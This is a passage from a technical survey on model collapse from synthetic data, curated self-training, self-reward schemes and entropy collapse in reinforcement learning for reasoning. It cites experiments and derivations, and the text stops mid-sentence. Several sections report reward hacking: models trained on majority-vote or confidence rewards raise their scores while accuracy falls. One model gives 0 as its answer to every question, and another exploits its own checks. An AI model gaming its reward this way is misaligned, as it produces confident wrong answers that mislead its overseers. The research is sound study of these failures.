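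Experiments with language models show milder harm than the theorem predicts. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on a mix of original and generated children's stories. Moderate synthetic shares slowed improvement, and the researchers expected a plateau to follow. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers larger models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their performance stayed within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% synthetic data, and the larger ones tolerated about twice the synthetic share that the smaller ones did. In Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, by contrast, larger models often degrade more, depending on the quality of the synthetic data and the size of the training set.

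None of these results directly measures lost variety. The quantity c² describes wrong answers, and a generator could give only correct answers while omitting most of the unusual ones.

### Filtering and the OLMo-2 experiment

One remedy is to detect synthetic text and remove it. Bakshi and Chakraborty calculate the effect of an imperfect detector. Suppose 10% of newly collected text is real, and the detector wrongly discards a tenth of the real text and lets through a fifth of the synthetic text. The real share rises to 33%, but only 27% of the collection is left. A detector that labels text at random halves the collection and leaves the real share unchanged. Detection also gets harder as models improve, because the two error rates can't both be low when real and generated text have nearly the same distribution.

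According to Turgeman and Tirer, perfectly detecting synthetic data brings only a limited gain when it is a minority of each batch. When it makes up 90% to 95%, discarding it from a pool of a million examples makes the pool effectively equivalent to about a thousand times as much real data as before.

Filtering for quality may leave only synthetic text. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on OLMo-2, a family of open language models far larger than those in most collapse experiments. In each round, a model generated a billion tokens and then continued pretraining on them. It had either no prompt or the first 3 or 64 tokens of a text from its original corpus. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks and the perplexity on the original corpus after three rounds.

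| Model and prompt | Score before | Score after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, none | 59.9 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.84 |
| 7 billion, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 58.4 | 11.04 | 11.99 |
| 7 billion, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.0 | 11.04 | 12.01 |
| 13 billion, none | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.24 |
| 13 billion, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 63.1 | 9.61 | 10.07 |
| 13 billion, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.12 |

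The declines are small but appear in every setting. To test filtering, the team had the 7-billion-parameter model generate three times as much text and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. Perplexity on the original corpus rose in all three cases. Training on the middle third prevented the loss on benchmarks, leaving the average score unchanged at 59.9. The test covered only one round, so it provides little evidence about whether the protection would last.

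Training on a billion tokens of real text gave better results than training on synthetic text at both model sizes. The real text raised the smaller model's score and left the larger model's almost unchanged, so the training settings alone do not explain the decline.

Nakamura and colleagues doubt that lost diversity was the main cause. They measured the average similarity between the generated texts and found no consistent relation to the scores. But this measure reflects the overall spread of a corpus and could easily miss the disappearance of rare facts. The smaller model writing without a prompt had its largest drop on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 29.0 to 26.0. Forgotten facts would produce such a drop, but so would a general decline in the quality of the text.

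The team concludes that successful self-training depends on information that people build into the process, such as carefully designed prompts and quality checks. Work on agents, which are models that carry out tasks in software environments, fits this view. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the ratio of synthetic to real data at which success falls 5% below the level reached with real data alone. The ratio is about 1.4 for records of the model's own attempts, 3.4 for synthetic tasks and 9.4 for synthetic environments. An environment responds to what the model does, so it can supply feedback that the model's own samples lack. Selecting samples by reward also adds information, although it can narrow the output in other ways.

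### Learning from other models

Another model's output can also supply information missing from a model's own training data. Suppose one company trains a model on a private collection of mathematics problems and another trains one on private medical notes. If text from both models is published on the web and both later train on it, each can learn some of what only the other had. Vu and colleagues find this benefit in theory and in experiments with language models. They also find that the models' performance on shared tasks becomes more alike, since they all learn from the same pool. The gain is likely to be smaller when the models' original training data overlap, as they do for many well-known models trained on collections such as Common Crawl, Wikipedia and books.

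*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) identifies which networks of models avoid collapse when models train on each other's outputs. A model has collapsed when its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of real data. A source is stable if it never updates, such as a supply of real data or a frozen model. A model collapses if it trains, directly or indirectly, on the output of a model that gets no data, even indirectly, from a stable source.

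In one of their examples, a model trains on two stable sources, and a second model trains only on the first model's output. Both avoid collapse, even though the second model's training data is entirely synthetic. A third model trains only on its own output and collapses. A fourth trains on the third model's output and a stable source, and it also collapses, because the stable source doesn't cancel out the third model's growing error. A stable source can still lack variety. For example, a frozen model can't pass on a rare diagnosis it never learned.

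Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models retain knowledge better than one. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the models' outputs and divided them up again. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but four models had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds. The sixteen-model group started badly and improved with time. The advantage of having several models grew with larger models and datasets. It also persisted when the researchers mixed in 10% real text.

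The experiment doesn't fully separate diversity from the amount of training. Each of the sixteen models saw only a sixteenth of the text per round, so it probably moved away from its pretrained weights more slowly. That could explain part of the benefit. The main experiment also generated text with beam search, which removes rare words by itself.

### What this implies for training on the web

One reason to worry is that the share of generated text is growing. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora is AI-generated. If most of the text developers collect became synthetic, the Gaussian results suggest that additional data would quickly lose value, while better models would make synthetic text harder to detect. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* goes further, claiming that even a small synthetic share can cause collapse and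 that recovery is nearly impossible. The claim about recovery depends on the original data being gone. A developer with an archive of older text can train a new model on it, although the archive will not contain anything people have written since.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most alarming predictions unrealistic because leading laboratories keep their old data when they train a new model, add real and synthetic text to it, and work to improve its quality. In the Transformer news article *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, people at AI companies gave a similar account and said synthetic data was already yielding results. This fits the theory, because developers who choose prompts, check answers and collect new text bring in information from outside the training loop.

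The sceptics' case is strong for average performance but weaker for rare content. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves consider the threat to the tails of the distribution real and warn that it can harm marginalized groups most. A model could improve on every common benchmark while losing a minority dialect or an unusual medical history. Most experiments on accumulation tracked average error, so they would not have detected such a loss.

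## What happens when only the best-scoring outputs are trained back in?

Selecting outputs by score adds information that an unfiltered loop lacks, but it can remove common outputs as well as rare ones. Which outputs it removes depends largely on where the score comes from. An accurate checker removes wrong answers and gives all correct ones the same score, while a score based on the model's own confidence favors outputs that were already common.

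### Sampling, selecting and repeating

Best-of-N sampling generates N answers to a prompt and keeps only the highest-scoring one. Expert iteration alternates this kind of selection with fine-tuning, and each improved model generates the next batch of candidates. The "expert" is the model combined with sampling or search, which finds better answers than the model usually gives in one try. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, the expert was the model combined with a search through possible moves.

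Each round of selection and retraining multiplies an output's probability by a factor that rises with its score. If a checker keeps only correct answers and the model is right a quarter of the time, correct answers become four times as likely and wrong ones disappear. If training instead keeps the best of N samples and no scores tie, the factor is N·u^(N−1), where u is the share of the model's outputs that score lower. With N = 4, the best output becomes almost four times as likely as before, the median output half as likely, and an output at the 25th percentile a sixteenth as likely. These factors assume that the next model learns the selected distribution exactly.

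### The exponential form

People choose less strictly than a best-of-N rule does. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per prompt, and users pick one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures ended up in JourneyDB, a public dataset on which others can train. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this by assuming that people pick a candidate with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. With K candidates, one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K. As K grows, the new distribution approaches

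$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

After t rounds, the probability of y is proportional to p₀(y)·e^(t·r(y)).

Recall that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a best policy of the same form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting it into the objective gives

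$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{base}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy π, and it is zero exactly when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of curated retraining therefore give the same distribution as KL-penalised training with β = 1/t. Adding rounds has the same effect as weakening the penalty, even though nobody in the curation loop explicitly optimizes a reward.

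Outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. If every correct solution has reward 1, strong training removes the wrong answers and leaves 86% algebra and 14% geometry, the same six-to-one ratio as before.

In practice, geometry can still disappear because finite batches cause the same drift as in unfiltered retraining. The token-by-token updates of actual reinforcement learning can also change the ratio.

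The odds between two outputs change by a factor of e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the gap between their rewards. Even a small gap has a large effect when β is small or there are many rounds.

| Reward gap | β = 1, or 1 round | β = 0.1, or 10 rounds | β = 0.01, or 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

Suppose a reward model scores replies with bullet points 0.1 higher than equally good replies without them, and the base model uses bullet points once in a thousand replies. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.01, the optimal policy uses them in 96% of replies. A learned reward model is much more likely than a pass-or-fail checker to make a model drop one of two equally good ways of answering, because it almost never gives two replies exactly the same score, while a checker often does.

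### Vanishing variance, and what real data changes

Ferbach and colleagues prove that curated self-training drives the expected reward to its maximum and the variance of the reward to zero. The quantity they track is the average of e^r. When the number of candidates is large, the reweighting formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^r] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^r]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}$$

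The average reward rises as long as outputs differ in reward, and it rises fastest when they differ most. Rewards have an upper limit, so the increases must shrink to zero, and the variance in reward shrinks with them. If the first model gives some probability to outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs.

Training only on the best-scoring outputs eliminates variety in reward, but not necessarily variety in the outputs themselves. If a thousand different pictures share the top score, they all remain in their original proportions. But if one picture scores slightly higher than the rest, it is the only one left.

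Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 of them, selected using a reward. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, the class proportions became more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

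Mixing in real data stops the collapse. With two real images for every selected synthetic one, the ten classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose and then leveled off. The expected reward provably stays above that of the real data. The KL divergence from the real data is also provably bounded if the curated share of each training set is below 1/K, where K is the number of pictures people choose from. With four pictures, the share must be below a quarter.

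If half of every training set is a fresh draw from the real distribution, a model that learns the mixture exactly will produce every kind of real output, however rare or low-scoring, at least half as often as it occurs in that distribution. Training only on selected outputs gives no such guarantee. If the training set is small, the real half can still miss very rare cases.

The guarantee about reward assumes that the curators agree. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers what happens when some curators choose by a different reward, as saboteurs paid by a competitor might. The expected true reward still rises if the two rewards are positively correlated across outputs, but if they are negatively correlated, it may oscillate or move away from its maximum, and adding real data isn't enough to restore the guarantee. The floor for rare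 cases doesn't depend on who the curators are, so real data protects variety better than quality here.

### Expert iteration on word problems

An early experiment on language models found that variety can grow at first. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) applied expert iteration to 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models on two sets of school-level word problems. They sampled 96 solutions per training question, discarded wrong and duplicate ones, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the rest. They repeated this for up to five rounds, until accuracy stopped improving.

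The study measured diversity in two ways, by comparing the exact text of solutions and by comparing only the sequence of intermediate calculations. Both measures rose over the first two rounds. After that, the diversity of calculations leveled off and in some cases fell slightly, while the 13-billion-parameter model kept producing new wordings of the same calculations, until almost every sample's text was unique.

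The early rise is consistent with the exponential form. Before training, the models' most likely answers were correct on only 3% to 6% of questions, so the first rounds mostly taught them to write solutions that worked at all. Removing duplicates also changes the reweighting. If 40 of the 96 samples are copies of one solution and two are copies of another, each solution enters the training set once, so a 20-to-1 ratio becomes 1-to-1.

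Havrilla and colleagues attribute the benefit to the variety of the generated training data. They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of solutions. After two passes through the data, 96 samples per question contained an average of 3.7 distinct correct solutions, and after four, only 2.9. Training on a small fixed dataset can therefore narrow a model more than expert iteration does, at least for a few rounds.

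### When the model supplies the score

For many tasks there is no checker, so researchers have tried using the model's own confidence as the reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the result sharpening. In the simplest case, the reward for a reply is the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Putting this into the KL-penalised optimum gives

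$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. In the earlier example, the ratio of algebra to geometry rises from 6:1 to 36:1, even though both methods are correct. Filtering with a checker instead would have kept the ratio at 6:1.

Such training can't add information about which answers are right. It can still raise accuracy, because a model may assign its highest probability to a good reply it rarely produces. Computing the probability of a given reply is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible replies can be computationally intractable. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks by drawing 50 replies and choosing the most probable one. This often did better than greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning a model on the chosen replies kept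 much of the benefit without the extra sampling.

The method depends on the base model giving its best reply a reasonable probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, finding the reply reliably takes thousands of samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm limited to sampling from the base model and evaluating probabilities can manage with fewer. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unfamiliar replies can sometimes find the best reply with fewer samples.

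The choice of algorithm also affects replies that are nearly as probable as the top one. Suppose the two most probable replies have probabilities of 30% and 29%. A batch of 50 samples almost certainly contains both, and best-of-50 keeps only the first, so the second disappears from the training data after one round. KL-penalised training at β = 1 raises the ratio of their probabilities only from 1.03 to 1.07. Huang and colleagues count the loss of the second reply as an advantage of best-of-N because they aim to find the single most probable reply, but it is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to keep both.

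### Rewarding the majority answer

Majority voting is a common self-reward for mathematics. The model samples several solutions to a problem, and those whose final answer matches the most common one get a reward of 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the effect of a full update on the probability p of the majority answer:

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

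At β = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.7. An answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The update doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong majority answer rises just as fast. Solutions that reach the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so in theory the model ends with one final answer but as many ways of reaching it as before.

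The answer's probability keeps growing only if each round measures the KL penalty from the latest model. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that if the reference model stays fixed, repeating the exact update changes nothing after the first time. The answer's probability rises from 40% to 64% and stays there. A correct minority answer loses probability once, but more training does not by itself eliminate it.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early on, training with majority-vote rewards matched or beat training with true answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Other self-rewards also failed eventually, though in different ways.

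| Self-reward | What scores well | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreeing with the most common answer | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole reply | Replies become too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average next-token entropy | Repetitive text |
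| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

A short reply has fewer token probabilities to multiply, so its overall probability is usually higher. Repeating a phrase makes the next tokens easy to predict, which lowers the average entropy. In both cases the model becomes more confident without getting better at solving the problems.

In the most extreme failure, a model gives the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority rewards, which reward an answer for matching the most common one among the model's samples. By step 846, the model was giving 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems, including one where its written reasoning had correctly found that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar. Because every sample ended in 0, all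 of them matched and received the full reward.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The formula for a single problem makes the early gains hard to explain. When He and colleagues used an entropy-based reward to train a model separately on each of 25 problems, its most likely answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model only became more confident. Yet training on individual problems with mostly wrong self-labels corrected the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on.

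Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, and each update sums contributions from many problems. In typical batches, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of a wrong label therefore depends on whether it pushes in the same direction as the other wrong labels.

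Suppose the correct labels push the model in a common direction, such as toward more careful arithmetic, while the wrong ones push it in unrelated directions. With four times as many problems, the common push becomes four times as large but the combined error only doubles, so in a large enough batch the errors hardly affect the direction of the update. If the errors also share a direction, they grow as fast as the useful signal, and a larger batch doesn't help.

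Measurements on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters fit this account. After correcting for sampling noise, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and the combined update still raised the expected rate of correct answers on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues also found that the update from true labels kept its direction when they flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, but not when they flipped the same fraction by a shared rule that targeted the longest correct and the shortest incorrect solutions.

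This supports majority voting only while the errors stay unrelated. Wilson and colleagues measured how aligned the errors were at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps, but many of the collapses that He and colleagues observed came after hundreds of steps. Training with true answers also ended with better results than training with majority votes.

### One answer for every problem

Collapse depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained with majority voting for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, it stayed stable even when nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, and accuracy on other problems still improved. They suggest that a model can memorize its answers to a few problems without changing much else.

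Ding (2026) describes a more detailed mechanism in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. Some parameters affect the answer to only one problem, while others shift the answers to all problems in the same way, for example toward 0. Each update averages over all N problems, so the parameters specific to one problem get only 1/N of the training signal, while a shared parameter gets the signal from every problem.

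In Ding's simplest model, every problem has two possible answers and the model samples three times. If one answer has probability p, the average push on its log-odds is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is zero at 50%, strongest at about 79% and zero again at 100%. If half the problems lean towards the first answer and half lean the other way, their pushes on the shared parameter can cancel. Sampling noise may then shift every problem slightly towards the first answer. This strengthens the push from problems that already lean that way and weakens the push from the rest, so the pushes no longer cancel and the shift grows.

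The growth stops once the problems become confident, since beyond 79% a further shift weakens the push. Collapse is therefore a race between individual problems becoming confident and the shared shift taking over. Adding problems slows the first process but not the second. The critical number of problems is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F_{\max}/F_0)}$$

Here δ is the size of the initial random shift, λ is how strongly the shared parameter moves each answer, F₀ is the push at the starting confidence, and F_max is the largest possible push. Halving λ makes the critical number about four times as large. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the critical number was 536. Above that number, the majority reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance. The closeness of 536 to He and colleagues' threshold means little,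 because Ding chose λ freely. In the simple model, collapse never occurs if all the problems start above 79% confidence, however many there are.

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version whose design canceled any shift common to all inputs never collapsed. Adding a shared bias brought collapse back, and nearly every run collapsed when the bias was strong. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the one-answer collapse in this network. However, the theory's predictions from measurements of the untrained network were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

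*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 ten-option questions, each answered with a single letter. When trained with self-rewards, the model came to give the same letter for most questions. A large enough bonus for spreading probability over the answers prevented this. With groups of 16 or more samples, one version of the training needed only 50% to 88% of the bonus predicted for escaping an already collapsed state. At some settings, the bonus could preserve variety but not restore it after collapse.

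Keeping answers varied doesn't guarantee that they are right. In Ding's Transformer, a bonus for balanced answers across the batch stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network had learned an arbitrary rule that produced both answers equally often.

He and colleagues had more success using a model's checks of its own solutions as the reward, on a task where checking is much easier than solving. They trained small Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The accuracy of the checks dropped around step 200 as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the share of solutions that were actually correct kept rising.

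## Why does entropy fall during reinforcement learning on reasoning, and can it be held up?

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the tokens in correct answers. Most of those tokens were already likely, so the model's next-token distributions get narrower and entropy falls. Several changes to the training algorithm can slow, stop or even reverse the fall. But higher entropy doesn't reliably make a model better at reasoning, because some of the lost variety is in mistakes or wording.

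### The covariance rule

A language model gives each token a raw score, or logit, z. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The effect of a small change in one logit on entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i\,(\ln p_i + H)$$

Entropy is minus the average of ln p, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability lies above the average. Multiplying by the change in each logit, Δz, and adding up gives

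$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i p_i\,(\ln p_i - \mathbb{E}_p[\ln p])\,\Delta z_i = -\mathrm{Cov}_p(\ln p,\ \Delta z)$$

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, use this rule to explain entropy collapse. When training mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If it mostly raises the logits of unlikely tokens, the covariance is negative and entropy rises.

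Suppose a model chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.802. The table shows the covariance per unit of change when training raises only one token's logit.

| Token raised | ln p | Distance from average ln p | Covariance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.36 | +0.45 | +0.31 | Falls |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.81 | −0.16 | Rises |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.50 | −0.15 | Rises |

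Raising the first logit by 0.1 should therefore lower entropy by 0.031, and an exact calculation gives 0.032. Raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H), here about 0.45, and increases it if the probability is below that.

In reinforcement learning, the advantage A determines how the logits change. Under natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for the shape of the softmax function, the change in a logit is proportional to A, and the table applies directly with "rewarded" in place of "raised". Under ordinary policy gradient, the change is proportional to p·A, because the model samples likely tokens more often and they therefore receive more updates. Under this rule, for the same advantage, rewarding the 0.7 token lowers entropy about 14.5 times as fast as rewarding the 0.1 token raises it.

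Penalties have the opposite effect. Hao and colleagues sort the possibilities into four cases.

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

All four occur in every batch, and entropy collapses when the two that lower it keep outweighing the two that raise it. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was high early in training, then shrank but stayed positive. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026), the covariance is positive because a pretrained model often already favors the tokens that lead to correct answers, which means likely tokens and rewarded tokens tend to be the same.

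Rewarding correct answers lowers entropy more than penalizing wrong ones. Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed quickly when they trained only on correct answers and stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones. Most sampled tokens are already likely, so rewards mostly raise the probability of likely tokens and penalties mostly lower it. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) also conclude, from theory and experiments, that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse. To counter it, they adjust the weight of those tokens in the loss.

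The rule has had mixed results in tests. Yu and colleagues compared successive checkpoints from 11 training runs and calculated the covariance over the full vocabulary. It predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, and the size of the change with a median error of 13%. Hao and colleagues, however, tested the estimate that Cui and colleagues make during training and found almost no correlation with the actual change at individual tokens. They attribute this to the estimate's assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own formula, which uses each token's probability and the entropy of its context, had a correlation of about 0.4 with the actual change.

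These results are compatible. Yu and colleagues tested the rule using measured logit changes, for which it is close to a mathematical identity. Their test therefore confirms the description of how entropy falls, but not the explanation of why the logits changed. Predicting logit changes from the advantages of a few sampled tokens is much harder, partly because a real network shares its parameters across contexts.

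### A law linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues also fitted a simple curve to accuracy R and policy entropy H:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since e^H is the effective number of next-token options, the law implies that accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, accuracy is 20% with two effective options, 47% with 1.1, and 50% at zero entropy, where it reaches its ceiling of b − a. Most of the gain comes while entropy is still well above zero.

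They fitted the curve to 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models were trained on mathematics or coding, without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through, the figures were 94% and 93%.

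The curve, when fitted to the first 36 steps of training Qwen2.5 models, also predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Three reinforcement-learning algorithms gave the same curve for the 7-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a and b changed smoothly with model size, so one could in principle use small models to predict the accuracy ceiling of a larger one.

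Cui and colleagues interpret the curve as a trade, in which the model uses up entropy to gain accuracy until no entropy is left. But a good fit can't establish this, because any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off together will trace a smooth curve, whether or not a gain in one requires a loss in the other.

Jin and colleagues tested the idea more directly by holding entropy up during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dropped sharply, recovered and then stayed near that value. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus. A model can therefore gain accuracy without a lasting loss of entropy, and b − a is at most a ceiling for training without intervention. Cui and colleagues say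 the law may not be universal, because other teams have seen different entropy patterns with other models or data.

There is still reason to expect learning to stall at very low entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, without entropy control, the policy gradient's size is at most twice the policy entropy. A model with almost no entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, so its attempts rarely differ in reward and the algorithm has little to learn from.

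### Clipping, repeated updates and data

GRPO usually splits each batch of sampled answers into parts and updates the model once per part. After the first update, the remaining answers come from a slightly outdated model, and engineers call training on them off-policy. GRPO's clipping rule compares each token's new probability with the one it had at sampling:

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

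With the standard thresholds of 0.2, a rewarded token stops receiving updates once r exceeds 1.2, and a penalized token stops once r falls below 0.8.

The upper clipping limit mainly holds back rare tokens. A rewarded token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping stops it. A token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to be clipped, which is impossible, so the limit never affects it. Upper clipping therefore suppresses increases in the probability of rare tokens, one of the two kinds of update that raise entropy. Lower clipping helps maintain entropy by limiting how far rare tokens in wrong answers can fall.

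Jin and colleagues changed the thresholds one at a time. Raising the upper one from 0.2 to 0.28 (known as Clip-Higher) prevented collapse and increased entropy. Raising the lower one to 0.28 caused the worst collapse, while reducing it to 0.12 kept entropy higher than the default did. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern when one side of the clipping is switched off, and concludes that a suitable choice of thresholds can prevent collapse without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus.

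More updates per batch amplify the effect of clipping on entropy. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch. With the default thresholds, more updates made entropy fall faster, and with Clip-Higher they made it rise faster. More updates also raised the reward on the training problems, but accuracy on mathematics tests improved by less than one percentage point.

Off-policy updates are not the root cause, though. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary GRPO, which makes eight updates per batch, with a strictly on-policy version that makes one. In both, entropy fell from about 0.25 to near zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. Petrenko and colleagues found a clearer difference on other tasks, where GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy and a strictly on-policy algorithm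 lost considerably less. The starting models may explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues trained a math-specialized model on math problems, where likely tokens and rewarded tokens should coincide most.

Entropy also falls faster when the training data is less varied. Jin and colleagues found that entropy dropped further with smaller training sets, and that sets of similar problems generally gave lower entropy than random sets of the same size. But a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

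Rounding errors can also lower entropy. Training software often stores log-probabilities in BF16, a low-precision 16-bit format. A token with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of −4.6, where BF16 values are about 0.03 apart. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding makes the ratio r too high on average. Rewarded tokens then hit the upper limit too early, and penalized tokens hit the lower limit too late. Both effects lower entropy. When they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, a run that had collapsed showed rapidly rising entropy instead. They suggest that some collapses in earlier studies were artifacts of numerical precision.

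### Is the objective or the optimizer to blame?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training objective itself often favors a narrow model, in which case better optimization only produces one sooner. The argument starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights the original model's probabilities exponentially by reward. When the penalty's weight β is 0.001, a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 is enough to put almost all the probability on the better answer.

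With a pass-or-fail checker, the best policy keeps correct answers in the same ratios as the base model, so no choice of β makes a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as collapse by design, because one answer can still have nearly all the probability. But this policy fails to add variety among correct answers rather than reducing it, so it can't explain why a rarer correct method would disappear.

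Actual runs can depart from this objective. Cui and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero by default. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that when GRPO includes the penalty, the usual code calculates a biased gradient and so doesn't optimize the intended objective.

Without a penalty, every mixture of correct answers earns the full reward, and the path of training decides which mixture the model ends up with. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out this path for a model that chooses directly among whole answers. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the ratio between answers i and j changes according to

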